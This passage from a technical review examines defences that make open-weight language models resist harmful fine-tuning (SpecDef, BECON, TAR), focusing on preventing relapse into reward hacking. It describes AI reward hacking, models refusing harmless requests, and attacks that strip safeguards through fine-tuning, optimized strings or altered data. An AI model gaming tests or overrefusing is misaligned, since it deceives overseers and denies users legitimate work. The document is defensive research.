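Models pretrained on filtered data did better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous text before training, so their model never learned much of the subject. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it was still at 48% after 510 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it passed 60% after 126 steps, while unprotected Llama took 10, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Filtering cannot help once a model has learned to hack, and a hack that a model discovers during reinforcement learning may never have been in the pretraining text.

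The other methods probably leave more room for later training. Rosati and colleagues measured the singular values in those models' weights and found them close to the unprotected model's. None of the methods had raised the curvature as SpecDef does, and several of the protected models could still learn unrelated tasks. A developer choosing from this table therefore has to choose between methods that leave a model trainable but hardly slow relearning at ordinary learning rates, and SpecDef, which reliably stops relearning but also blocks other training.

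### Accidents, attackers and reward hacking

Rosati and colleagues judge their method differently in the safety setting, where the danger is an accident, and the security setting, where the danger is an attacker. In the safety setting, their aims include limiting the developer's liability. In the security setting, they assume the attacker has the weights and some skill and money, but not enough to train a comparable model from scratch.

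SpecDef offers little protection in the security setting, because an informed party can restore the model's trainability with resources that grow only linearly with model size. Rosati and colleagues prove this themselves, and conclude that the method may deter people with little skill or computing power but not a state.

Such accidents do happen. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning aligned models on harmless tasks such as math tutoring weakens their safety behavior unpredictably, even when the developer means no harm. A relapse into reward hacking during the developer's own training would be the same kind of accident, and it would happen under conditions much like those of the SpecDef tests, with a standard optimizer and an ordinary learning rate.

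In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues suggest that constraints like theirs could protect against unsafe behavior that rewards encourage, such as reward hacking. Shortly afterward, they list as a limitation that their method "prevents training on all distributions". Together, these remarks imply that the method would keep a model from learning to reward hack by blocking all of its further training.

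The SpecDef experiments did not cover reward hacking, and all the language-model tests used supervised fine-tuning. There is still good reason to expect SpecDef to work against hacks learned by reinforcement learning. The extra curvature comes from the weights, not the training data, and reinforcement learning also updates the weights by small gradient steps. But its learning rates and number of steps may be quite different, and both affect how well SpecDef works. In an image-generation test with a multiplier of 10,000, SpecDef stopped a model from relearning Van Gogh's style at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but at 10⁻⁶ the model recovered the style about as fully as an unprotected one. A long reinforcement-learning run at a low learning rate could overcome SpecDef in the same way.

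Rosati and colleagues think later methods could limit the slowdown to particular kinds of data. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports progress toward this. Its method combines curvature with plateaus, regions where the loss is so flat that training makes little headway. Nguyen, Le and colleagues say it resists harmful fine-tuning while "largely maintaining" the model's ability to learn other things. If that holds up, it removes SpecDef's main drawback. They tested it on harmful fine-tuning and unlearning, where harmful and harmless data differ much more than cheating and honest solutions to the same programming problem do.

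### Retraining a deformed model

SpecDef's consequences for a developer who must correct the model again follow from how it works, but nobody has measured them on a reward-hacking model.

SpecDef stops attackers by making further training break the model, but the developer's own alignment training would break it too. This matters because a correction can miss a loophole. When Beigi and colleagues closed two loopholes, the hacking moved to the third. If a developer applied SpecDef to a coding model after such a correction, training on honest solutions would diverge within a few steps, just as training on hacks would, and the model would go on using the remaining loophole.

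Spectral deformation is not designed to provide a learning rate that allows corrective training but prevents the model from learning the hack. If the developer lowers the rate far enough for the model to learn honest solutions, a flawed reward can probably teach it the hack again at the same rate. Lowering the multiplier has the same drawback, and could even make the model relearn the hack faster.

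Customers could not fine-tune a deformed model, so companies could not sell fine-tuning as a service on it. The GPT-OSS-20B result matters most here, because many customers would use LoRA to adapt a model to their documents. With a multiplier of 10,000, LoRA training broke the model by step 10 at all three learning rates tested. Capability updates, which are a large part of how a developer improves a model between major releases, would fail for the same reason.

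A developer can avoid most of this by keeping a copy of the model from before the alteration, correcting and updating that copy, and then reapplying SpecDef, which takes seconds. This works well for a model that the developer gives to others. It doesn't protect the developer's own training, which uses the copy without the obstruction. A corrected coding model usually encounters its next leaky test suite during that training, so SpecDef would be missing where a relapse is most likely.

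The developer of an open-weight model can still correct it by keeping an undeformed copy, but this doesn't let users correct the deformed model they downloaded. If they find that it cheats on their tests, they can't train the fault away as they could with an ordinary open-weight model. They have to wait for the developer to release a corrected version, and the fault remains for anyone who doesn't download it.

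## Immunization by conditioning: slowing one task and sparing others

SpecDef blocks all training, including corrective training. Researchers working on model immunization have instead tried to slow training on one task without affecting others. They do this by controlling the condition number, which depends on the training data as well as the weights. For reward hacking, this approach can work only if the hacking data differ enough from the corrective data.

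### What the condition number does to training

In a model with many weights, the curvature of the loss is a matrix called the Hessian. Its singular values measure the curvature along its main directions. The condition number κ, the ratio behind the slowdown described for SpecDef, is the largest of these divided by the smallest nonzero one:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

A linear model with two weights and a squared loss might have a curvature of 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. At a learning rate of 1/10, the first weight reaches its best value in one step, and the second takes 44 steps to come within 1% of its best value.

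If the first curvature is raised to 1,000, the learning rate has to fall to about 1/1,000, and the second weight needs 4,603 steps. After 100 steps it still has 90% of the gap to cover, compared with less than 0.003% when the condition number was 10.

For bowl-shaped losses, a standard result limits how far the weights w can be from their best values w* after t steps, at a learning rate of one over the largest curvature:

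‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖²

A large κ makes the factor 1 − 1/κ close to 1, so the guaranteed progress per step is tiny.

### A definition of an immunized model

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned this into a definition for a simple kind of model. The model has a feature extractor, which converts each input into a list of numbers, and a final layer that computes an answer from them. The developer publishes the extractor. Someone with a harmful aim keeps it fixed and trains a new final layer on harmful data, a procedure called linear probing. The extractor in the definition is also linear, meaning that it multiplies the input by a matrix θ. It counts as immunized if:

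- on the harmful data, the condition number is much larger with the extractor than on the raw inputs;
- on the harmless data, the condition number is no larger with the extractor than on the raw inputs;
- the model performs about as well on its original task as before.

The harmless data here are the model's pretraining data. The definition doesn't cover any third task, so fine-tuning for a customer's own project could become slower without violating it.

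One extractor can slow training on a harmful task without slowing it on a harmless one. Suppose harmful inputs vary only in features A and B, harmless inputs vary only in C and D, and all four features vary by the same amount. An extractor that shrinks B to a tenth of its size raises the harmful task's condition number from 1 to 100, because curvature scales with the square of the feature, while the harmless task's stays at 1. The model loses no ability, since a final layer can multiply B by ten, but training takes much longer to find that larger weight.

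Real tasks share features, which makes it harder to slow one without slowing the other. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on house sales. The harmless task was predicting lot size for one group of houses, and the "harmful" task was predicting sale price for another group with different zoning. When they tried only to raise the harmful task's condition number, it rose 90-fold, but the harmless task's rose 72-fold. Their full method, which also lowers the harmless task's condition number, multiplied the harmful one by 19 and cut the harmless one to about a twentieth of its original value.

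They then tried the method on image classifiers, where the theory no longer strictly applies. On ResNet-18, a small network, it raised the condition number for recognizing car models 2.4-fold and lowered accuracy on the original task from 68.2% to 62.4%. On a vision transformer, a more modern design, the condition number rose 7.9-fold and accuracy on the original task rose by a percentage point. The effect on original-task accuracy therefore varied a good deal between networks, even for the same harmful task.

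### Why shared prompts defeat it

The difficulty for reward hacking appears in the formula for the curvature. Let X be a matrix with one training input per row and Y the matrix of target answers. The new final layer has weights w, and its squared loss is

L(w) = ‖Xθw − Y‖²

Differentiating once gives the gradient, and differentiating again gives the Hessian:

- gradient: 2θᵀXᵀ(Xθw − Y)
- Hessian: 2θᵀXᵀXθ

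The target answers Y appear in the gradient only as a constant, so they drop out of the Hessian, and the curvature depends only on the inputs and the extractor. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm therefore needs the harmful inputs but not the harmful answers. In the house-price test, the two prediction targets had no effect on the conditioning, and the method could separate the tasks only because the houses were different.

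They also note that if the inputs of two tasks vary along the same main directions, in the same order, no extractor can worsen the conditioning of one task while improving that of the other. Reward hacking is an extreme case. The following argument is an inference from their formula, not a result they report, and it holds exactly only in the linear case.

If the hacking examples and the corrective examples answer the same coding prompts, they share the same X and therefore the same Hessian, whatever extractor the developer chooses. No extractor can then make the model count as immunized against hacking but open to correction, because one condition number would have to be both much larger than its original value and no larger than it.

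The slowdown is also exactly equal in both directions. Training a corrected model to hack moves it from the best weights for honest answers, w_honest, to the best weights for hacks, w_hack, and correcting it again moves it back. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix in both cases, and the starting errors differ only in sign, so both directions take the same number of steps at the same learning rate.

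For example, suppose two prompts have features (10, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is (10w₁ − y₁)² + (w₂ − y₂)², which has curvatures of 200 and 2 and so a condition number of 100. The honest targets are both 0 and the hacking targets are both 1. At a learning rate of 1/200, moving from the honest weights to within 1% of the hacking weights takes 459 steps, and so does moving back. If the developer changes the extractor to raise the condition number to 1,000, each direction takes 4,603 steps.

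A full language model differs from this case in several ways, and some of them might let an obstruction tell the two kinds of data apart:

- A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Once a hack and an honest solution diverge, their inputs differ too. They still share the prompt and often the opening of the answer, as in the cheating data that He and colleagues used.
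- Fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, not just a final layer. The Hessian then gains a term that does depend on the target answers. Nguyen and colleagues leave this term out of their curvature estimate because it is often negligible.
- The loss is not a simple bowl, so the curvature near the corrected weights can differ from the curvature near the hacking weights. The journey out and the journey back need not take equally long.

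Reinforcement learning adds another difference because the model generates its own training answers. If a corrected model rarely hacks, a flawed reward has few hacks to reinforce, whatever the model's curvature. These differences do not establish that selective obstruction works for reward hacking, but a method would have to rely on them because the prompts do not distinguish the two tasks.

### BECON: flat regions as well as high curvature

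Nguyen and colleagues brought the approach to language models with a method called BECON. They point out that the standard bound only limits how slow training can be, so a large condition number permits slow training but does not ensure it. In the two-weight example with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, the condition number is 1,000, but training finishes in one step if only the first weight is wrong.

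Their own analysis adds the size of the gradient. If the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights, each step of harmful training accomplishes little. BECON therefore trains the model on refusals to harmful requests while adding two further goals:

1. It takes a small trial step in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, measures how much the loss falls, and adjusts the weights to make that fall smaller. Examples whose loss changes most count for more.
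2. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient for each. The squared length of a group's gradient is a cheap stand-in for curvature. Training pushes the largest of these up and the smallest down, which should raise the condition number.

In the linear case, the gradient cannot separate hacks from corrections that share a prompt, even though it depends on the target answers and the Hessian does not. The gradient equals the Hessian multiplied by the remaining error, and the error when correcting a hack differs only in sign from the error when learning it. A plateau that slows learning the hack would therefore slow the correction equally. In a full network, the flat region might lie only around the corrected weights, so a model that had left it could be easier to correct. However, a hack that the developer had missed would already be in the model at those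 weights, and the flat region might slow its correction too.

Which of the two goals contributes more depends on the customer's task. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. In one test, 20% of a customer's 1,000 math examples were harmful. After ordinary refusal training and this fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious questions. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. On two other customer tasks, sorting film reviews and news articles, raising the condition number alone produced most of the reduction. They also report that a direct adaptation of the 2025 method to language models did not reduce harmful answers.

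BECON was less effective when the attacker had the weights and trained only on harmful data. The table gives the share of malicious questions the model answered harmfully. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Harmful training | BECON | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 1.0% | 13.0% |
| 10 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 3.4% | 16.3% |
| 20 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| 50 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 50.2% | 43.4% |
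| 100 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 52.5% | 55.8% |
| 5 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.3% | 9.6% |
| 5 epochs at 10⁻⁴ | 47.9% | 54.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. The table comes from a single run per setting, which matters for the comparison because RepNoise's score varies with the random seed. When they repeated the 20-epoch test with three seeds, RepNoise's score ranged from 15.7% to 44.4%, while BECON's stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%.

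The same immunized model could still learn harmless tasks, though it lost some general ability. The first three rows of the next table show accuracy after harmless fine-tuning, and the others show benchmark scores without that fine-tuning.

| Test | Original model | After BECON |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| AGNEWS (topics of news articles) | 84.10% | 88.47% |
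| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 18.17% | 15.97% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.66% | 45.14% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.94% | 42.54% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.30% | 71.74% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 58.96% | 55.26% |

The losses of 4.6 points on ARC-Easy and 3.7 on HellaSwag are larger than SpecDef's loss of about one point, but BECON did much better than SpecDef on trainability. The drop on GSM8K is harder to interpret. A model given ordinary refusal training instead of BECON reached only 12.23% after the same math training, so refusal training seems to account for much of the drop, and BECON recovered part of it.

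The inputs in all three harmless tasks look nothing like requests for harmful help. By the linear argument, immunization should spare such tasks most easily, so the scores are weak evidence about its effect on corrective training.

### Protection that fits one training set-up

Immunization methods are usually designed against a simulated attacker who uses a particular harmful dataset and training procedure. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods, including the one by Zheng and colleagues but not BECON, under training that differed from the simulation. They changed the harmful data, the training procedure or the starting weights, one at a time.

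The protection score is the percentage by which an immunized model performs worse than an unprotected one after the same harmful training. Zero means the immunization no longer helps, and a negative number means the immunized model learned the harmful task better. For the 2025 method, the harmful tasks were four kinds of image recognition.

| Harmful task | Original set-up | Different optimizer (Adam) | Slightly altered training images | Immunized using synthetic images |
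|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 20.99 | 4.54 | −2.25 | 6.71 |
| Vehicles (VMMRdb-196) | 35.58 | 10.09 | 26.55 | 6.45 |
| Flowers | 5.61 | 0.93 | −1.43 | −4.98 |
| Dishes | 4.65 | 2.92 | 2.53 | not tested |

The researchers changed each pixel of the images by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, calculating the changes to help the final layer learn. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

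The other three methods also weakened. Two of them, IMMA and CLAMP, protect image generators from learning an artist's style. Li and colleagues raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁴, the value in the original evaluations, to 10⁻³. Across the five artists, IMMA's protection fell from 18–24 to 1–5, and CLAMP's fell from 18–40 to 1–24. Li and colleagues also multiplied some of the generator's weights by 10 and divided others by 10, so that its outputs stayed the same. SpecDef rescales weights in a similar way to make training harder, but here the rescaling made relearning easier. For one artist, CLAMP's protection dropped from 31 to 7.

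CLAMP failed on language models too. After ordinary harmful training, three small protected models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of test requests. When the researchers added a 20-token string, optimized against the protected model, to every training request, the rate rose to between 60% and 82%. The string also made harmful training more effective on unprotected models, so part of the rise is unrelated to immunization.

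A developer whose own training accidentally brings reward hacking back is not optimizing strings or altering images to defeat the protection, as an attacker might. But developers change optimizers, learning rates and datasets all the time, and each of those changes weakened the protection. Moving from imitating example hacks to reinforcement learning on a leaky test suite would be a bigger change than any of them.

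Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a developer knows how the next training run will work. The developer could tailor the protection to that set-up and use a different one for corrections, so that the protection's overfitting made it somewhat selective. The evidence for this is not encouraging, because knowing the attacker's learning rate in advance did not fully restore the protection. When Li and colleagues rebuilt IMMA and CLAMP using that higher rate, the protection was still weaker than in the original set-up for all five artists, and less than half as strong in nine of the ten cases.

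In its own tests, BECON resisted a different harmful dataset in the customer simulation, keeping harmful answers below 3%, but it failed at the higher learning rates in the open-weight test.

### A trainability test for reward hacking

A trainability test for reward hacking needs corrective data on the same prompts that elicit the hack, not only unrelated tasks. It could run as follows, with an unprotected copy of the corrected model going through every step for comparison:

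1. Train the protected model on coding problems with leaky tests, and count the steps until hacking passes a set rate.
2. Train the model that has returned to hacking on the same problems with complete tests, and count the steps until hacking falls below a set rate.
3. Separately, apply the protection to a model that still has a second, uncorrected hack, and count the steps needed to remove that hack.

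The third step matters because the second could make correction look easier than it would be for a hack the developer missed. Relearning to hack changes the model's weights, and the protection may wear off in the process. A missed hack is already present when the protection is applied, so correcting it has to start from the protected weights.

The useful measure is how much a protection slows relapse divided by how much it slows correction. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained took about 20 steps to correct and 22 to relapse. If a protection made both ten times slower, at 200 and 220 steps, the ratio would be 1, as expected from the linear argument. If relapse took 220 steps but correction still took 20, the ratio would be 10, a benefit that SpecDef cannot offer the developer.

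The protection in these experiments depended so much on the optimizer and the learning rate that one ratio from one set-up would not be enough. The test would have to cover several of each, as well as the reinforcement learning that the developer expects to use next. It should also report how many runs diverged, because a model that breaks in the second or third part of the test cannot be corrected. Unrelated tasks such as sorting news articles would still be worth including for the sake of customers, but their scores should be reported separately from the corrective ones.

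## Tamper-resistant training (TAR): benign fine-tuning and lost capability

BECON prepares a model for harmful training by simulating one small step of it, while Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates a whole run. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of a model on hazardous text, measured what the copy had learned, and adjusted the original so that the next copy would learn less. They found that the protected model could still learn a harmless subject, which a model altered with SpecDef probably could not. However, TAR lowers general ability much more than SpecDef, which changes benchmark scores by about a point.

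### How TAR works

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard, even one that fine-tuning would easily remove. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the researchers used random mapping, which trains the model to convert each piece of a hazardous text into a fixed random vector. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random mapping lowered its accuracy on the biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6% on average.

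The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It runs for 750 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, test the copy on other hazardous text and calculate which change to its weights would make it safer.
3. On ordinary text, calculate which change to the original weights would best preserve the model's general ability.
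4. Apply a weighted sum of these changes to the original weights and discard the copy.

The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the updates to the original weights are the outer loop. Together they search for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over the attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain, the retain loss, is low when the original model still works well on ordinary text. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

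The retain loss has two parts. For an ordinary text x, it is

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the text. The other term measures how far the model's internal activations, h, have moved from those of θ₀, the model before the second stage. The retain loss therefore keeps the model close to θ₀ on whatever text the developer chooses as ordinary.

Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the attacked ones would require tracing a change through all 64 steps, which takes too much computation for billions of weights. The researchers therefore assume that the attack moves the weights by a fixed amount wherever it starts, so they can apply the change calculated for the copy directly to the original. This approximation can be crude. In the earlier one-weight example, if each step multiplies the error by 0.9, moving the starting weight by 1 moves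 the weight after 44 steps by only 0.01, but the approximation gives 1. The approximation is more accurate where the loss is nearly flat, because the steps there hardly depend on the starting point.

A flat loss is also what the researchers wanted. They first considered maximizing the copy's loss on hazardous text, as earlier work had done. The model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, but the loss stayed low later in the attack. They then maximized entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next words. After enough rounds, the copy's predictions stayed close to random throughout the simulated attack.

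This protection lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one biology attack at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the loss stayed at or above 7 for all 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to giving the correct next word a probability of about one in 1,100. Longer inner loops protected the model for longer but required more computation. SpecDef takes seconds, whereas TAR's 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 steps of simulated attack, and the researchers used eight high-end graphics cards to protect an 8-billion-parameter model.

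TAR can also protect a behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. To protect refusal, the researchers replaced the entropy goal with pairs of answers, each containing a refusal and a harmful reply, and trained the original model so that the attacked copy would still prefer the refusal. A version for reward hacking would probably pair an honest solution with a hack.

### How well the protection holds

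Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their models with 26 kinds of fine-tuning for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, and the attacks differed in optimizer, learning rate, data and batch size. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions, with RMU, one of the unlearning methods in the SpecDef comparison, for contrast.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks |
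|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR's protection was much stronger than RMU's, though it varied for LoRA and for some learning rates outside the range used in the simulated attacks. It was also less effective when other researchers chose the attack. Rosati and colleagues tested a TAR model with their biology relearning test, which ends when the score passes 60%.

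| Learning rate | Unprotected Llama | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 steps | not reached in 510 steps (31%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 126 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 76 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 66 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR resisted fine-tuning better than the other earlier methods in that comparison, and the score rose by less than two points. At every higher rate, the model relearned the subject. This took roughly three to seven times as many steps as it did for the unprotected model, but the delay was still short.

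The two sets of results look inconsistent because Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance over hundreds of steps at learning rates above 10⁻⁵. The most likely explanation is the difference in training data. Tamirisa and colleagues used passages of biology text in their simulated attacks, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions in the same format as the test. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in other immunization methods.

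An experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues also shows how much TAR depends on developers anticipating attacks and simulating them during training. An early version was vulnerable to attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence, which raised biology accuracy to 58.7%. After they added a similar attack to the simulations, that figure fell to 29.7%, and the average across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

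Qi and colleagues tested TAR independently and found that its resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier, more consistent results to a software fault that had reused shuffling orders from the simulated attacks used in TAR's training. After they fixed it, the protection still held for 500 steps in nearly all cases but became unpredictable after that, and a developer's own reinforcement learning can run for much longer.

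### The economics test

To test whether TAR blocks harmless learning, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two protected models on economics texts for two epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. They measured the models' knowledge of economics with high-school questions from MMLU.

| Model protected against | Economics before | Economics after | Hazardous knowledge before | Hazardous knowledge after |
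|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models improved by four to five points, and little or no hazardous knowledge returned.

The researchers did not report the same training on an unprotected model, which is the comparison the trainability condition requires, so the result doesn't show that TAR leaves learning unimpaired. The five-point gain could be most of what an unprotected model would have gained from the same texts, or a small part of it.

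The economics test also used a low learning rate, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated biology attacks. Rosati and colleagues found almost no relearning at 10⁻⁶ and recovery within 126 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the test's rate was between one where the safeguard held and one where it failed. A customer who trained at 10⁻⁵ to save time might get different results for both economics and safety.

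Other kinds of harmless training remain untested:

- **Other subjects.** Economics has little in common with biology or chemistry, so it should be among the easiest subjects to spare. A vaccine laboratory adapting the model to its own documents would be a harder case. The general-ability scores would not reveal the problem either, because the researchers left out the MMLU subjects related to each protected topic.
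- **Changes of behavior.** The test added knowledge. A developer may also want to change how the model acts, for instance to make it admit when it cannot solve a problem. The closest evidence comes from the refusal version of TAR, which the researchers trained for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to improve its general ability. They gave no scores from before that training.
- **Correction of the protected behavior itself.** Nobody tried to undo or refine the part of the model that TAR protects. For reward hacking this matters most, since the training that corrects a missed hack uses the same coding prompts as the training that TAR would have rehearsed against.

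Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge out, the attacked model's general knowledge was poor afterward. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's concern. But they warn that people with harmless aims must keep hazardous text out of their training data or risk ending up with a bad model.

Data can feasibly be checked for weapons-related biology, but reward hacks are harder to detect because they pass the tests and may look like working programs. Customers who fine-tuned a hack-resistant coding model on their own past code could damage it without knowing why. Corrective data might cause the same damage even if it contains no hacks, because it closely resembles the data TAR would have trained against. Both points are inferences, but a test on economics texts could not rule them out.

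### What TAR costs in general ability

In the original experiments, TAR lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7% for the biology model, from 68.2% to 56.5% for chemistry and from 68.2% to 60.7% for cybersecurity. The average loss was 10.6 points, before any further training. The refusal version lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point measure of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

Both stages of TAR reduce capability. Random mapping alone lowered the biology model's MMLU score to 59.7%, accounting for more than half of the total drop. The simulated attacks alone lowered it to 62.5%, but a model trained that way still answered 47.3% of the hazardous questions before any attack. A developer who wants a model to be safe both before and after fine-tuning therefore needs both stages, and the model loses capability from each.

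The weight λ_TR in the objective also affects how much general knowledge the model loses. Raising it from 1 to 4 improved protection, lowering accuracy on hazardous biology after attacks by 4.7 points (from 39.9% to 35.2%), but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.8 points (from 62.5% to 54.7%).

Other groups later measured larger losses. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own TAR models and others protected by SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning destroy a model's general ability. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, MMLU accuracy was 68.0% without protection, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. TAR lowered accuracy by about four times as many points as SEAM, although both were trained on the same conversations.

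*TamperBench* tested the model released by TAR's developers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question. The undefended model scored about 0.45 out of 1, and the TAR model scored about 0.18.

Part of that gap came from the format of the answers. In 22% of its responses, the TAR model did not give the letter of an option as instructed, often writing out the option's text instead. The automatic grader marked these responses wrong, and the researchers attribute 8 points of the drop to this. When they had another language model regrade the answers, the score rose by 6 points, to 0.24. By either estimate, about 20 points of the loss came from wrong answers. The formatting failures are also a problem for anyone whose software expects answers in a fixed format.

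Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and 10% on MMLU-Pro, so these scores are easier to compare after allowing for it. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Undefended | With TAR | Share of the score above guessing that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original biology model | 67.3% | 54.7% | 30% |
| MMLU, model trained by Kuo and colleagues | 68.0% | 47.4% | 48% |
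| MMLU-Pro, released model, regraded | 45% | 24% | 60% |

The three models went through different training, so the table does not give a single figure for the capability lost to TAR. The loss is substantial in every case and greatest on the most demanding benchmark. A developer who checked only MMLU might underestimate the effect on difficult work such as programming.

### Instructions and wrongful refusals

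Knowledge benchmarks don't measure everything ordinary users notice. Kuo and colleagues also gave Llama models of three sizes harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They measured how often each model wrongly refused, and compared its answers with reference answers using ROUGE-L, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 100.

| Parameters | Wrongful refusals, original | Wrongful refusals, SEAM | Wrongful refusals, TAR | ROUGE-L, original | ROUGE-L, SEAM | ROUGE-L, TAR |
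|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 29.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| 3 billion | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 31.0 | 30.2 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 31.6 | 31.3 | 28.9 |

TAR hurt the smallest model most, reducing its ROUGE-L by about a fifth, compared with less than a tenth for the 8-billion-parameter model. SEAM left ROUGE-L almost unchanged but made the largest model refuse harmless requests more often than TAR did.

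Results on one model family may not carry over to another. On Google's Gemma 3 1B, TAR raised wrongful refusals from 0% to 13.5%, but its ROUGE-L was slightly higher than the original model's (27.1 compared with 25.8). The researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I'm just an AI", so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

The 8-billion-parameter TAR model lost fewer than three points on ROUGE-L but more than 20 on MMLU. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, which is weak evidence that an answer is correct. A model's wording can stay close to the original's after it has lost much of its knowledge, so a developer would need both kinds of test.

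These refusals matter less for reward hacking, because protecting a model against hacking would not involve teaching it to refuse harmful requests. A comparable side effect, which no one has measured, might be that a coding model abandons solvable problems or avoids legitimate edits to test files because they resemble a hack.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

Other defenses reduced capability even more than TAR did in the *TamperBench* tests. CTRL rewrites a model's training data into more predictable text, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. T-Vaccine disturbs selected layers during safety training so that the model learns to withstand disturbance. These methods lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of two Llama 3 models from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing. The models still gave harmful answers after malicious fine-tuning.

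CTRL's lost capability seems to come from its training data or settings rather than its rewriting method. A model trained on the same mixture of public datasets without the rewriting failed in the same way, copying an answer from the worked examples in the prompt instead of solving the question. Without worked examples, the CTRL model scored 0.08 and the other model scored 0.03. The researchers had already cut the training from 50 passes through the data to 5 because the longer version made the model forget too much.

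T-Vaccine's low score may have a different explanation. The T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness after customers had fine-tuned the model for a task, so the method may not have been designed to work well before that. The low score might not matter to a company that always fine-tunes a model before using it, provided that fine-tuning restores the lost ability, but the model would be nearly useless to anyone who used it as released.

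How much general ability a model loses also depends on the defense's settings. In its main comparison, *TamperBench* used the default settings from each defense's original paper. It then searched for better settings for two defenses, on three models each. These were Booster, which, like part of BECON, limits how much a single step of harmful training can achieve, and a version of TAR. The tuned versions lost less general ability in five of the six cases. Booster's loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 14 points to 8 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and TAR's fell from 13 points to 7 on the base version of the same model.

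The search selected settings only for how harmless they left the model after an attack, so a search that also counted general ability might reduce the loss of capability further. Still, a loss of seven or eight points is almost a fifth of what these models scored originally.

Tuning also improved protection, but only against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which 2% of the data were harmful. It lowered the harmfulness score after the attack, measured out of 1, from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against a full-strength attack, every version of both methods scored at least 0.82.

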